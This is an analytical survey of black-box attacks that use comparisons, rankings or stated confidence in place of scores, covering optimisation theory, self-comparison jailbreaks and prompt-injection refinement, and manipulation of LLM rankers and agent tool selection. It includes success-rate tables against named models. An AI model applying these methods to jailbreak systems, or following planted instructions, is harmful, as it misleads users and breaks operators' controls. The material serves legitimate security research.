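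Let $L$ measure how sharply the loss can curve, let $R$ be a bound on the starting distance from the minimum, and let $A = LR^2/\varepsilon$, so a larger $A$ means a more demanding target. For smooth convex losses, Richtárik and Mahran's method needs about $d\sqrt{A}$ comparisons, ignoring logarithmic factors. The best possible method with exact scores needs the same order of queries when $A$ is between 32 and $d^2$. With $d = 1{,}000$ settings and $A = 10{,}000$, that is about 100,000 queries. The best earlier comparison methods scaled as $dA$ and $d^2$, or 10 million and 1 million here. The logarithmic factors are not negligible, since one is about 17 in this example, but seeing one bit instead of an exact number adds far fewer queries than the difference in bits would suggest.

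Random errors in comparisons can reveal some of the information about steepness that exact comparisons leave out. In *First-Order Information from Noisy Comparison Oracles*, Chen, Scheinberg and Xiong (2026) studied comparisons that are close to a coin toss for nearly equal candidates and more reliable for larger gaps. How often the answers agree then shows how large the gap is relative to other gaps. Estimating the gradient this way, up to an unknown constant factor, takes about $d^2/\varepsilon^4$ comparisons, far more than finding only a direction from exact ones.

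Noisy comparisons can reveal the size of a score change as well as its direction, which matters when an attacker wants one input that works across many requests. Suppose two kinds of shopping request are equally common, and an edit raises a product's score by 3 on one kind and lowers it by 1 on the other. The edit helps on average, but it would hurt if the changes were +1 and −3. Exact comparisons on single requests give the same results in both cases, so the attacker can't tell them apart however many queries they make. With noisy comparisons, the larger change would give more consistent answers, so the attacker could tell which case applied.

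### How many comparisons a ranking contains

A complete ranking of $m$ candidates contains $m(m-1)/2$ pairwise comparisons. If the system shows only the top $k$ in order, it reveals $km - (k^2+k)/2$ of them. For ten candidates, the top three give 24 of the full ranking's 45 comparisons. A best-of-$n$ choice shows that the winner beat each of the others, which gives $n-1$ comparisons, or nine for ten candidates.

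These counts exaggerate how much the search speeds up. For smooth convex losses, Saha, Feldman and colleagues (2023), in *Faster Convergence with Multiway Preferences*, compared two ways of asking about many points at once. Submitting $m$ separate pairs together cuts the number of rounds by a factor of about $m$, up to a limit of $d$. Seeing only the winner among $m$ points cuts it by a factor of about $\log m$, and they proved that no method can beat this by more than a constant factor.

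A text example shows where the logarithm comes from. A seller with three possible edits to a description can write eight versions, one for each combination of edits, and ask which is best. The winner beat the three versions that differ from it by one edit, so the seller learns whether to keep each edit, given the other two. The choice of a winner implies seven comparisons but settles only three yes-or-no questions, and three is the base-2 logarithm of eight.

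Even this advantage depends on fairly reliable choices. Saha and colleagues cite earlier work on a different model, in which better candidates are merely more likely to win. In that model, asking about larger sets may not speed up the search, because the extra randomness cancels the benefit.

### Turning a ranking into a step

ZO-RankSGD is an algorithm that uses whole rankings to estimate a direction. Tang, Rybin and Chang (2023), in *Zeroth-Order Optimization Meets Human Feedback*, designed it for people ranking the outputs of AI models, but it works with any ranker. Starting from a point $x$, each round goes as follows:

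1. Draw $m$ random directions $\xi_1, \dots, \xi_m$ and create the candidates $x + \mu\xi_i$, where $\mu$ is now a small step size.
2. Submit all the candidates and receive the top $k$ in order.
3. For every pair in which candidate $i$ is known to be better than candidate $j$, calculate $\xi_j - \xi_i$, which points from the better candidate towards the worse one.
4. Average these differences to get an estimate $g$ of the direction in which the loss rises.
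5. Move the opposite way, from $x$ to $x - \eta g$, where $\eta$ is the length of the step.

With a full ranking of four candidates, from $\xi_1$ (best) to $\xi_4$ (worst), the six differences combine into a simple weighted sum:

$$-g = \frac{3\xi_1 + \xi_2 - \xi_3 - 3\xi_4}{6}.$$

The search moves strongly towards the best candidate and away from the worst, and the middle two affect the move less. If the ranker returns only the winner, the move is $\xi_1$ minus the average of the other three.

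A single estimate can be badly off, but Tang and colleagues proved that the average estimate points in a direction of rising loss as long as $\mu$ is small enough and the loss isn't already almost flat. If $\mu$ is too small, though, the candidates look the same to a human judge, who then can't rank them. To choose the step length, the algorithm submits the current point along with the points reached by steps of several lengths, and keeps whichever is ranked best. If that is the current point, the round has produced no improvement.

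The formula also shows why a longer ranking works better than a larger pool. When only the winner is known, every comparison involves that candidate, so the randomness in its direction affects the whole estimate. The formula weights the error from comparisons that share a candidate at 0.36 for a full ranking of ten candidates and 0.99 for the best of a hundred. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the full ranking of ten did better, even though it contains 45 comparisons and the best of a hundred contains 99.

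Tang and colleagues also tested ZO-RankSGD on two standard mathematical functions with 100 variables, allowing every method 15 queries per round. It performed about as well as a similar method that saw the actual values, and better than one limited to pairwise comparisons. It also matched the value-based method on three simulated robot-control tasks, where each query ranked five attempts. Hiding the score therefore made little difference to performance in these tests, but they covered only a handful of problems, all with settings that can vary continuously.

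In a final test, the three researchers ranked pictures from Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and used the rankings to adjust the random numbers it starts each picture from. A few rounds improved details such as fingers. When they used scores from CLIP, a model that rates how well a picture matches a caption, instead of their own rankings, some results looked worse to them than the starting pictures. But they showed only selected examples.

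### What carries over to text

Most of these guarantees assume that the attacker can change an input by arbitrarily small amounts in any direction. This is roughly true of image pixels but not of text. No word is 1% of the way from "steel" to "chrome", and an attacker can't average the differences between ten product descriptions and subtract the result from an eleventh.

The other assumptions also fit text poorly. Convexity rules out a good description that is separated from a better one by a series of bad ones. Tang and colleagues don't assume convexity, but they guarantee only that the search reaches a point where the loss is nearly flat, and that point may not be a good one. Smoothness means that small changes have small effects, but inserting "not" can reverse a verdict. Scheinberg and Xiong assume that all the answers fit a single consistent order. They also assume that there are no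 whole regions of ties, but a model that refuses a thousand different requests in the same words may produce such a region.

These failures affect the upper bounds more than the lower bounds. As Jamieson and colleagues point out, their lower bounds also apply to larger classes of functions, including ones with many valleys, because a bigger class can't have an easier worst case. The upper bounds, which guarantee that the search succeeds, don't carry over. The theorems therefore refute the general argument that a search must be slow because each answer carries only one bit, but they don't show that comparisons are enough to break a language model.

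Results on discrete problems match text more closely, and they show that hiding scores can increase the number of guesses an attacker needs by anything from a negligible to an enormous amount. *Ranking-Based Black-Box Complexity* (Doerr and Winzen, 2011) analyses two guessing games in which the attacker has to find a hidden string of $n$ zeros and ones. In one game, the score is the number of correct positions, and the attacker needs on the order of $n/\log n$ guesses whether the system reveals the scores or only the ranking of all guesses so far.

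In the other game, the positions carry weights of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, so the attacker can tell from an exact score which weights the guess has earned. Even if the attacker doesn't know which position has which weight, $\lceil\log_2 n\rceil + 2$ guesses are enough, or 12 for a string of 1,000. The survey *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (2018) confirms that an attacker with only the ranking needs more than $n-1$ guesses on average, or more than 999 for the same string. Simple hill climbing, changing one position at a time, gets close to that. Hiding the score therefore helps most when a single number combines many separate checks and the attacker can work out each result from it.

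If every possible edit to a text raises or lowers its score by a fixed amount, a search can find the best combination of edits with relatively few comparisons, even when only some combinations are allowed. Cohen-Addad, d'Orsi and colleagues (2025) proved in *Combinatorial Optimization using Comparison Oracles* that about $n^2$ comparisons, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to find the best permitted combination of $n$ items. A hundred edits have about $10^{30}$ combinations, but about 10,000 comparisons, multiplied by those logarithmic factors, are enough. Choosing the comparisons may still take an impractical amount of computing.

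Real edits interact, however. Adding a boiling time might improve a short description but clutter a long one. If the interactions follow no pattern, even exact scores won't make the search fast. Doerr and Winzen cite a proof that merely finding a string that no single change can improve takes on the order of $2^{n/2}\sqrt{n}$ exact-score queries in the worst case, or about $10^{16}$ for 100 yes/no choices.

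## Asking a language model to compare attacks on itself

Chatbots don't normally rank attacks, but an attacker who sees only a chatbot's text can ask it for a comparison, and so learn more from a failed attempt than that it failed. Zhang and colleagues gave a model two versions of an attack on itself, asked which was closer to the attacker's goal, and used the answers for hill climbing.

In each round, a program alters the best version of the attack so far. For an image attack, it recolours a randomly placed square, with a limit on how much any pixel may change. For a text attack, it replaces part of a string attached to the prompt with random word fragments. The comparisons only guide the search, so the program still has to submit an attack in the ordinary way to find out whether it works.

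An attacker can also use the method to refine instructions planted for someone else's AI agent to read, an attack known as prompt injection. The attacker can't see the victim's conversation but can run the comparisons from their own account on the same model. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the comparisons used the same documents and tasks as the final attack, but a real attacker would often have to guess them.

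### Why ratings failed and comparisons worked

A more obvious approach is to ask the model to rate its confidence from 1 to 100 and look for changes that move the rating. Zhang and colleagues tried this on Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model that reads images as well as text. Because the model is open, they could see its logits, the raw numbers it computes for each possible output before converting them into probabilities. They used the logits to alter a picture step by step, and at each step asked the model how confident it was that the picture still showed its original subject. Most of the ratings were 0, 5 or 95. Closed models showed the same pattern, and models often refused to rate a jailbreak prompt.

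Most small changes left the rating unchanged, so the attacker learned almost nothing from it, even though three possible ratings could in principle carry 1.6 bits and a comparison carries only one. A comparison makes the model choose between two versions even when it would rate both at 95.

Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang (2025), in *Language Models Prefer What They Know*, found a similar weakness in ratings in a study that did not involve attacks. They cite an earlier result in which GPT-4 reported the same confidence, 0.9, on half of the examples in 12 datasets. They had five models answer questions from 14 test sets and choose which of two answers they were more sure of. Scores built from these comparisons, much as chess ratings are built from games, were better than direct ratings at identifying which answers to trust. The average gain was only 3.5% on a measure of accuracy that lets a model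 skip the questions it is least sure about. But these comparisons were between different questions, whereas an attacker has to distinguish two nearly identical inputs, where a coarse rating is least useful.

On Qwen, the comparisons agreed with the logits on average, but the model sometimes missed an improvement or approved a change that made the attack worse. Suppose one random change in ten helps, and the model recognises 40% of the helpful ones. The search then needs 25 tries per improvement instead of ten, but the attack never gets worse. Now suppose the model also approves 5% of the harmful changes. In a hundred tries, the search accepts four helpful changes and 4.5 harmful ones, so slightly more than half of the changes it accepts make the attack worse.

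Wrong approvals are the more dangerous error because harmful changes are much more common than helpful ones. Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen made this error only when the two versions had similar logits, so each backward step was small. It missed improvements more often than it approved harmful changes. Jamieson and colleagues assumed roughly this pattern, with errors concentrated on near-ties, when they proved that noisy comparisons can match the convergence rate of noisy scores. Closed models approved changes more readily than Qwen did, but nobody outside the companies could check those approvals against logits. Zhang and colleagues did not publish a similar check for text attacks on any model.

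### Using confidence expressed in words

A model's stated confidence can guide an attack if the attacker collects enough of it. *Confidence Elicitation* (Formento, Foo and Ng, 2025), which appeared eight months before the comparison attack, used it to make two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, misclassify text. The models had to judge whether film reviews were positive, sort news stories by topic, and answer yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning. The attack replaced up to five words with near-synonyms, keeping a replacement if it lowered the model's stated confidence in its current answer. An automatic similarity measure ruled out edits that changed the meaning too much.

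To get a finer signal than a single rating, Formento and colleagues asked the model for up to 20 guesses and then for its confidence in each, on a five-step scale from "lowest" to "highest". Every guess adds weight to the answer it names, and a more confident guess adds more. If $\alpha_c$ is the total weight behind answer $c$, the score for that answer is

$$\mu_c = \frac{\alpha_c}{\sum_j \alpha_j},$$

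which is the mean of a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about proportions. One guess slipping from "high" to "medium" moves this score slightly, so it can register small changes to the text even though every individual label is coarse.

Chen, Tang and Chen (2025) extended the method in *Exploiting Prompt-induced Confidence for Black-Box Attacks on LLMs*. They found that the wording of a prompt can change how confident a model says it is without changing its answer, and added sentences urging the model to think carefully or check its facts. The table gives the share of correct answers that each attack turned into wrong ones.

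| Model and task | Better of two label-only attacks | Stated confidence | Extended version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, film reviews | 9.7% | 19.7% | 33.9% |
| Llama, news topics | 26.7% | 30.7% | 36.0% |
| Llama, yes-or-no questions | 29.7% | 45.7% | 77.0% |
| Mistral, film reviews | 16.1% | 17.9% | 30.2% |
| Mistral, news topics | 26.4% | 38.3% | 54.2% |
| Mistral, yes-or-no questions | 31.0% | 39.3% | 75.7% |

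The attack using stated confidence beat the label-only attacks in every row. When it succeeded, it took 11 to 43 queries on average, compared with 20 to 159 for SSPAttack, one of the two label-only methods. But averaged over all attempts, including failures, it used more queries than SSPAttack in four of the six rows. The high success rates on yes-or-no questions are also partly due to the models' low accuracy. They answered only about 60% of these questions correctly before the attack, so many of their correct answers were probably little better than guesses and easy to overturn.

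The gains in the last column are hard to attribute to the extra sentences, because Chen, Tang and Chen also added a second way of editing words and did not test the two additions separately. All three of their sentences brought Llama's stated confidence closer to its accuracy on every task, but on Mistral the gap widened in five of nine cases. The extended attack was much weaker against two other small models on the yes-or-no questions, overturning 12% of Gemma2-9B's correct answers and 23% of Qwen2.5-7B's.

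### Comparisons against log-probabilities

Zhang and colleagues tested the comparison attack on larger models. Where the interface provided log-probabilities, they also ran a second attack that used them. Their image tests used 57 photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection, that the target models had recognised correctly. The attacker had 1,000 queries per photograph and could change each colour value by up to 32 on a scale of 0 to 255. An attack succeeded if the model then answered that the photograph did not contain its subject.

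Some attacks started from a transferred image, which the researchers had already altered to fool three versions of CLIP, hoping it would fool the target too.

| Target | Comparisons | Log-probabilities | Transferred image alone | Transferred image, then comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 5.3% | 93.0% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 21.0% | 96.5% | 68.4% | 71.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 47.4% | 82.5% | 75.5% | 77.2% |
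| Llama-3.2-11B | 26.3% | 45.6% | 57.9% | 71.9% |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 28.1% | 10.5% | 63.2% | 70.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.8% | 87.7% | 92.9% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 35.1% | unavailable | 71.9% | 80.7% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 45.6% | unavailable | 35.1% | 59.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 14.0% | unavailable | 49.1% | 56.1% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26.3% | unavailable | 31.6% | 64.9% |

Log-probabilities guided image attacks much better than comparisons did, except on the larger Llama model, which the paper does not explain. They probably worked better in general because an image attack builds up from many tiny gains. A log-probability can reflect each of these gains, while Qwen's comparisons missed many.

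The results for text were different. Zhang and colleagues adapted 56 prompt injection cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on AI agents. Each case combined a routine job, such as summarising a document or reviewing a CV, with a planted instruction. The attack succeeded if the model carried out the forbidden action, for example by calling a function that sends an email.

| Target | Before the search | Log-probabilities | Comparisons |
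|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 42.1% | 61.4% | 75.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 32.1% | 85.7% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 23.2% | 76.8% | 75.0% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 28.6% | unavailable | 55.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 26.8% | unavailable | 62.5% |

Out of 56 cases, comparisons succeeded in one more than log-probabilities did on GPT-4o mini and one fewer on GPT-4o. With so few cases, the test could easily have missed a real difference of ten percentage points, but it could not have missed a gap as large as those on most of the image models. On the two Claude models, which return no log-probabilities, comparisons roughly doubled the success rate.

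For jailbreaks, the researchers used 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set, and allowed 200 queries per request. Two language models judged whether the replies were harmful, so the results include any errors those judges made.

| Target | Before the search | Log-probabilities | Comparisons | Mean queries with comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8% | 100% | 100% | 32.4 |
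| Llama-3.1-70B | 0% | 100% | 100% | 15.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 54% | 100% | 100% | 6.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 28% | 56% | 98% | 4.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0% | unavailable | 100% | 12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | unavailable | 40% | 79.3 |

Comparisons did far better than log-probabilities on GPT-4.1 mini, although a comparison carries less information. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the log-probability attack triggered the model's defences by pushing directly for an agreeable opening word, while a request to compare two prompts looked harmless. The log-probabilities may also have measured the wrong thing, even if precisely. *Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) makes this point about prompt injection, where an attack succeeds only if the model makes a particular function call with the right details. A model can become more likely to begin with "Sure" without becoming more likely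 to make that call.

Withholding log-probabilities therefore seems to protect models much more against image attacks than against text attacks. The evidence for text comes from six models across the two kinds of attack. On three of those models, attacks using log-probabilities and attacks using comparisons both reached 100%, so any difference between them could not be seen.

### What the comparisons added

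Comparisons contributed little to some of the highest success rates. The transferred images alone fooled GPT-4o mini on 53 of 57 photographs, and the search added one more. It also added only one against Qwen2.5-VL-72B. The search helped much more against Claude Opus 4, raising the total from 18 photographs to 37, and against Claude Haiku 3.5, raising it from 20 to 34.

The jailbreaks also started from text that other researchers had written for each model in an earlier attack. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on two models with random starting strings, most of the attacks still worked. Success on Llama-3.1-70B stayed at 100%, and the average number of queries rose from 15.2 to 16.6. The prepared text made more difference on Claude Sonnet 3.5, where success fell from 100% to 78% without it and the average rose from 12.5 queries to 27.9.

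A search also gets many chances to succeed, while the "before" figures measure success without any search. The natural control is to try equally many random strings without using the comparisons, but the paper reports no such test. On GPT-4.1 mini, 28% of requests succeeded before the search. If every new try had the same chance, an attacker would need 3.6 tries on average. The reported search took 4.9 queries, so repetition alone might explain much of that result.

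Repetition is a less convincing explanation for Claude Sonnet 3.5. To succeed after 12.5 tries on average, an attacker would need about an 8% chance on each try. All 50 initial attempts failed, which would happen only about 1.5% of the time at that rate. This calculation is only a rough check because it treats all requests as equally hard and every query as an independent attempt.

*Learning to Inject* includes a control of this kind, though with a different search. Its attack, AutoInject, trains a small language model by trial and error to write strings that make a planted instruction more effective, with up to 260 tries per task. Most early strings fail, which gives the small model little to learn from. So a separate model, usually GPT-4o mini, compares each string with the best one so far and gives a probability that the new one is better. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr removed the comparisons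 and the learning in turn, on 144 banking tasks.

| Version of the attack | Success on GPT-4.1-nano | Success on GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons and learning | 97.7% | 36.6% |
| Learning only | 95.1% | 25.0% |
| Comparisons only | 88.3% | 19.4% |
| Neither | 90.5% | 17.4% |

With neither, the small model wrote many strings and kept whichever worked best. This succeeded 90.5% of the time on the easier target, so comparisons could add little there. On GPT-5-nano, comparisons added 11.6 percentage points when the small model could learn from them, but only two when it couldn't.

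The researchers also tried hill climbing with random word fragments, which is closer to Zhang and colleagues' search. This method used the same comparisons, along with feedback on whether each string had worked, but succeeded on only 16.0% of the GPT-5-nano tasks. This suggests that comparisons are of little use against a hard target without a good source of new candidates. But these comparisons came from a separate model, and the target's own comparisons might be more accurate.

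### Are more capable models easier to attack?

In a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, Zhang and colleagues concluded that improvements in capability "directly enhance vulnerability" to this attack. They argue that a better model gives better comparisons, which guide the attacker better.

The results for the Qwen models support this. Attacks guided by a model's own comparisons fooled the smallest on 3 of 57 photographs, the middle one on 12 and the largest on 27. The smallest model always chose the first image, even when the researchers swapped the two, so its answers gave no information about the images. In a harder test, the attack had to make the model recognize a particular wrong object and no longer recognize the right one. This failed on the Qwen and Llama models because their comparisons were too poor, but it succeeded on stronger models.

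The log-probability results suggest that larger Qwen models give the attack better guidance and are not inherently more fragile. When the search was guided by log-probabilities, which do not depend on the model's ability to compare, the attack succeeded on 93.0% of photographs against the smallest Qwen model and 82.5% against the largest.

Outside the Qwen family, the pattern mostly disappears. The larger Llama model was fooled on 16 photographs and the smaller one on 15. GPT-5 mini was harder to fool than the older GPT-4o mini, at 35.1% against 50.8%. Among the Claude models, the search succeeded most often on Haiku 3.5, the smallest, at 45.6%, followed by Opus 4 at 26.3% and Sonnet 3.7 at 14.0%. That order changed when the search started from transferred images, which put Opus 4 first at 64.9%.

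The text results are also mixed. Llama-3.1-70B needed about half as many jailbreak queries as the 8B version, which is consistent with the claim. But Claude Sonnet 4 resisted 60% of the jailbreaks, while Sonnet 3.5 resisted none. For prompt injection, the researchers gave GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 3.5 extra defensive instructions because attacks on them would otherwise have been too easy, so comparing these two models with their larger counterparts is unfair.

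Training can also remove the signal by making a model refuse to compare. GPT-4o mini consistently refused to compare jailbreak prompts, although it compared images and prompt injections without difficulty. The claim is most plausible for models that are willing to compare and equally hard to fool. Among those, the one that compares best should be the easiest to attack, but few real models differ only in how well they compare.

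More capable models aren't consistently more vulnerable to other kinds of attack either. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, paired language models as attackers and targets in more than 600 combinations. More capable models were better attackers, but attacks succeeded much less often once the target was more capable than the attacker. Self-comparison might avoid part of this problem, because the model that judges the attacks is always as capable as the target. No experiment has tested that idea directly.

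*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. Models with higher scores on a test of difficult science questions were slightly harder to attack, but the correlation was weak and not statistically significant (r = −0.31, p = 0.3). Within the Claude 4.5 family, the attack success rate fell as capability rose, from 1.3% on Haiku to 1.0% on Sonnet and 0.5% on Opus. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar science scores, but attackers succeeded nearly twice as often on Gemini. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its raw capability.

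Two other studies from 2026 conflict on whether smaller models are more susceptible to prompt injection. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of prompt injections against agents, attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time on GPT-5, 12.6% on the newer GPT-5.4 and 8.4% on the smaller GPT-5-Nano. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) tested 13 models on injections from real web pages and found small models the most susceptible, at 4.2%, compared with 1.2% for large open models and 0.6% for closed ones. It also warns that a low rate can simply mean that a model failed to produce a usable answer. None of these studies used the target's own comparisons, so they show how easily models follow planted instructions, not how well models guide an attacker.

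No one appears to have published a repeat of the self-comparison attack on any model released in 2026. The newest models that Zhang and colleagues attacked were GPT-5 mini, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, all from 2025. They told OpenAI and Anthropic about the attack before submitting the paper, so those companies have had time to train later models against it. *Learning to Inject*, the closest follow-up, also used older targets. It tried Claude Haiku 4.5, but that model kept asking for clarification before acting, and the benchmark expects an agent to act at once.

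## Ranked lists and the choice of one candidate among many

A chatbot can refuse to compare two attacks on itself, but search engines, shopping assistants and AI agents that pick one tool from a list have to compare candidates to do their job. Most of these systems show an order or a winner without the underlying scores, so an attacker has to build a substitute for the score from the visible output.

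### Reordering products without seeing their scores

The relative order attack of 2021 targeted image search, where a shopper uploads a photo and gets back similar products. Zhou and colleagues altered the uploaded photo very slightly so that a few chosen products appeared in the order the attacker wanted. To profit from this, a seller would have to get shoppers to search with doctored photos, for instance by publishing them on a web page.

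An attacker who saw the similarity scores could measure how far each pair of products was from the desired order. Zhou and colleagues replaced the scores with a rank correlation computed from the visible list. For each pair among the $k$ chosen products, let $s_{ij} = +1$ if both products are visible and in the desired order, and $s_{ij} = -1$ otherwise. The measure is the average over all pairs:

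$$\tau_S = \frac{2}{k(k-1)} \sum_{i<j} s_{ij}.$$

Suppose the list shows A, B, C, D, E and the attacker wants A, E, D, C, B. The four pairs involving A are already right and the other six are reversed, so $\tau_S = (4-6)/10 = -0.2$. A product that drops out of the visible list counts as wrong in every pair it belongs to, which steers the search away from changes that spoil the results altogether. The measure is coarse, with only eleven possible values for five products, and it changes only when two products swap places or one enters or leaves the list.

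In laboratory tests each attack had 1,000 queries. The table gives the average $\tau_S$ on a collection of product photos when the attack used one of the two strongest search methods and changed each colour value by at most 4 on a scale of 0 to 255.

| Products to reorder | Whole ranking visible | Top 50 visible | Only as many places as products |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.284 | 0.287 | 0.154 |
| 10 | 0.325 | 0.298 | 0.104 |
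| 25 | 0.229 | 0.130 | 0.025 |

An unaltered photo scores 0 on average, because the desired orders were random, and a score of 0.284 means that 64% of pairs were in the desired order. Very short lists hurt the attack most, since almost any disturbance pushes one of the chosen products out of view. With the whole ranking visible, an attacker who had the model's gradients reached 0.932 on five products, so seeing only the order was much less effective than full access at this budget. An attack that tried unrelated random changes reached 0.229, so building on earlier answers added little.

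Zhou and colleagues then attacked the live image search of the retailer JD, which returned 50 products per photo and allowed free users 500 queries a day. At that rate, a single attack with the 1,000 queries used in the laboratory would have taken two days. In their showcase, they put five products into the desired order with 200 queries in just under three minutes, changing no colour value by more than 1. In a larger sample with only 100 queries per attack, the average $\tau_S$ was 0.187 for ten products and 0.039 for 25. On Microsoft's Bing image search, with larger changes to the photo, it was 0.452 for five products, 0.152 for ten and 0.001 for 25. The attacks could therefore reorder a few products on commercial systems within a modest budget, but they failed with 25. Because the systems and the permitted changes differed, these figures don't isolate the effect of having 100 queries instead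 of 1,000.

JD's interface returned similarity scores, but the researchers ignored them to make the test harder. They also found that the attack could not reorder products with the same score, however it searched. For one textbook photo, all the products in places 22 to 50 were tied.

### When a language model does the ranking

*Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports a search guided only by an AI shopping assistant's rankings. A language model drafts an argument or a mock customer review for the product being promoted, a program appends it to the product's listing, and the assistant ranks the ten products again. If the new ranking isn't similar enough to the one the attacker wants, the model revises the draft and the loop repeats.

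One experiment covered 3,000 products in 15 categories on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 and Grok 3, always promoting the product that came last in the search results. With the more effective kind of added text, that product reached first place 80.3% of the time. Without added text, it never reached the top five, because the models mostly kept the search engine's order.

The effect is large, but it is hard to say how much of it came from the rankings. The first draft is already a persuasive text, written by a model that knows the desired order, and the main figures don't separate its effect from that of the later revisions. Jin and colleagues also tried a version that used the assistant's rankings only as examples to make a small open model imitate the assistant, then optimised a string with that model's gradients. This version reached first place only about a third of the time.

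Cleaner evidence comes from two attacks that Nimase and colleagues ran with the same attacker model. A tree search that tested suffixes on the ranker gained more than three times as much as writing one suffix without testing it. Replacing the 8-billion-parameter attacker with a 14-billion-parameter one did not close the gap. The gain went from 0.053 to 0.051 for the untested suffix and from 0.179 to 0.177 for the search. The search made many more attempts, so part of its advantage may come from picking the best of many texts rather than learning from failures, but both require the ranker's output.

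The two studies measured different things, so those gains can't be compared directly with the much larger 80% figure. Nimase and colleagues tried every item as a target, shuffled each list into ten orders and took the median rank, so an attack got no credit for overcoming one bad position. They also showed how much such choices matter by scoring one published attack's texts twice. The mean gain was 0.25 under the attack's own evaluation script and 0.05 under the shared one.

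### Three views of a best-of-n choice

Many assistants show only the winning candidate. How much an attacker can learn from it depends on what else they see, as the case of eight candidates shows.

Someone who sees all eight candidates and the winner can learn up to 3 bits of information. If they wrote all eight texts themselves, that is enough to answer three yes-or-no questions.

A customer of a service that drafts eight replies and delivers the best one sees only the winner. Suppose the drafts are independent and the customer knows what typical drafts look like. Let $u$ be the share of typical drafts that the winner beats. The best of $n$ has density $n u^{n-1}$, and averaging the base-2 logarithm of that density gives a ceiling on what the winner reveals about the system's preferences:

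$$\log_2 n - \frac{n-1}{n}\log_2 e.$$

For $n = 8$ this is 1.74 bits. Hiding the losing drafts therefore removes less than half of the maximum leakage, but only if the customer knows what the drafts are usually like. If half of all drafts contain a customer quotation and the system always prefers those that do, 255 winners in 256 will contain one. A customer who doesn't know how common quotations are among the drafts can't tell whether the system prefers them or the drafting model nearly always adds them.

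A seller who supplies one candidate and learns only whether it won is in the weakest position. If all eight candidates are equally likely to win, the answer carries at most 0.54 bits. This limit rises to one bit for a candidate that wins half the time and falls toward zero for one that rarely wins.

### The long stretch without signal

If the seller's text is better than a share $q$ of the rivals it might meet, and each round brings seven independent rivals, the text wins a round with probability $q^7$.

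| Share of rivals the text beats | Chance of winning | Average tries per win |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.006% | 16,384 |
| 50% | 0.8% | 128 |
| 75% | 13% | 7.5 |
| 90% | 48% | 2.1 |

An edit that lifts a text from the 25% level to the 50% level makes it 128 times as likely to win, but the seller would probably still see only losses. With a full ranking, the seller would quickly see the improvement.

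When rival listings stay fixed, the difference between seeing a full ranking and seeing only the winner is larger. For example, a kettle might rank last of eight, with a description that has seven parts and ten possible wordings for each. Getting one part right moves the kettle up one place. With the full ranking, the seller can fix one part at a time and finish within 70 queries. If the assistant names only the winner, its answer stays the same until all seven parts are right, so the seller has to search ten million combinations, which takes about five million queries on average. Real descriptions don't divide so neatly, but any search that starts far from winning has the same problem, because hill climbing can't begin until some version of the description wins.

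An attacker can shorten the period before any wins are visible by starting with a candidate close to the winner, repeating the test until rare wins appear, or practising on a system that reveals more. Attacks on tool selection have used all three methods.

### Getting an agent to choose one tool

AI agents use external tools to look up the weather, query databases or send email, and they choose among these tools largely by reading their names and descriptions. Tool makers who want more business have a reason to influence that choice, and criminals may want an agent to run a malicious copy of a legitimate tool.

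Sneh, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ToolTweak*, assumed that the marketplace shows each tool maker how often agents choose its tool, which combines individual wins and losses into a rate. In each of ten rounds, the agent handled 100 requests with five suitable tools to choose from, and a language model then rewrote the target tool's name and description based on its selection rate. The researchers compared this search with a fixed boast appended to every description. They also had the agent restate all the descriptions in neutral language before choosing. Without an attack, the agent chose each tool about 20% of the time on average.

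| Agent | Fixed boast | Search | Fixed boast, restated | Search, restated | New search against restating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 68.7% | 81.6% | 30.2% | 48.6% | 59.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 56.1% | 48.7% | 21.3% | 30.1% | 37.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76.4% | 73.6% | 37.5% | 63.3% | 67.9% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 89.5% | 50.7% | 22.7% | 32.7% | 44.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.1% | 34.0% | 20.4% | 27.2% | 34.4% |
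| Qwen 2.5 7B | 61.3% | 45.9% | 32.7% | 34.3% | 46.7% |

On five of the six agents, the boast did better than a thousand-query search. These agents were easy to persuade, so a high selection rate does not prove that an attacker exploited an oracle.

Feedback looks more valuable once the agent restates the descriptions. The search then beat the boast on every agent, but what it had learned may not be the reason. It had also changed the tools' names, which the restating left alone, and Sneh and colleagues found that names have a strong influence. Running a new search against the restating agent tests adaptation better, and it added 5 to 12 percentage points. Some of that gain may be luck, because each search is credited with its best round. If a tool's true rate stayed at 20% and the requests were independent, the best of ten rounds would still average about 26%.

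A search that measures selection rates can also go through a stretch without signal. A tool that agents choose once in a thousand requests will get no calls in 100 requests about 90% of the time. This search avoided the problem because an average tool started with a fifth of the calls.

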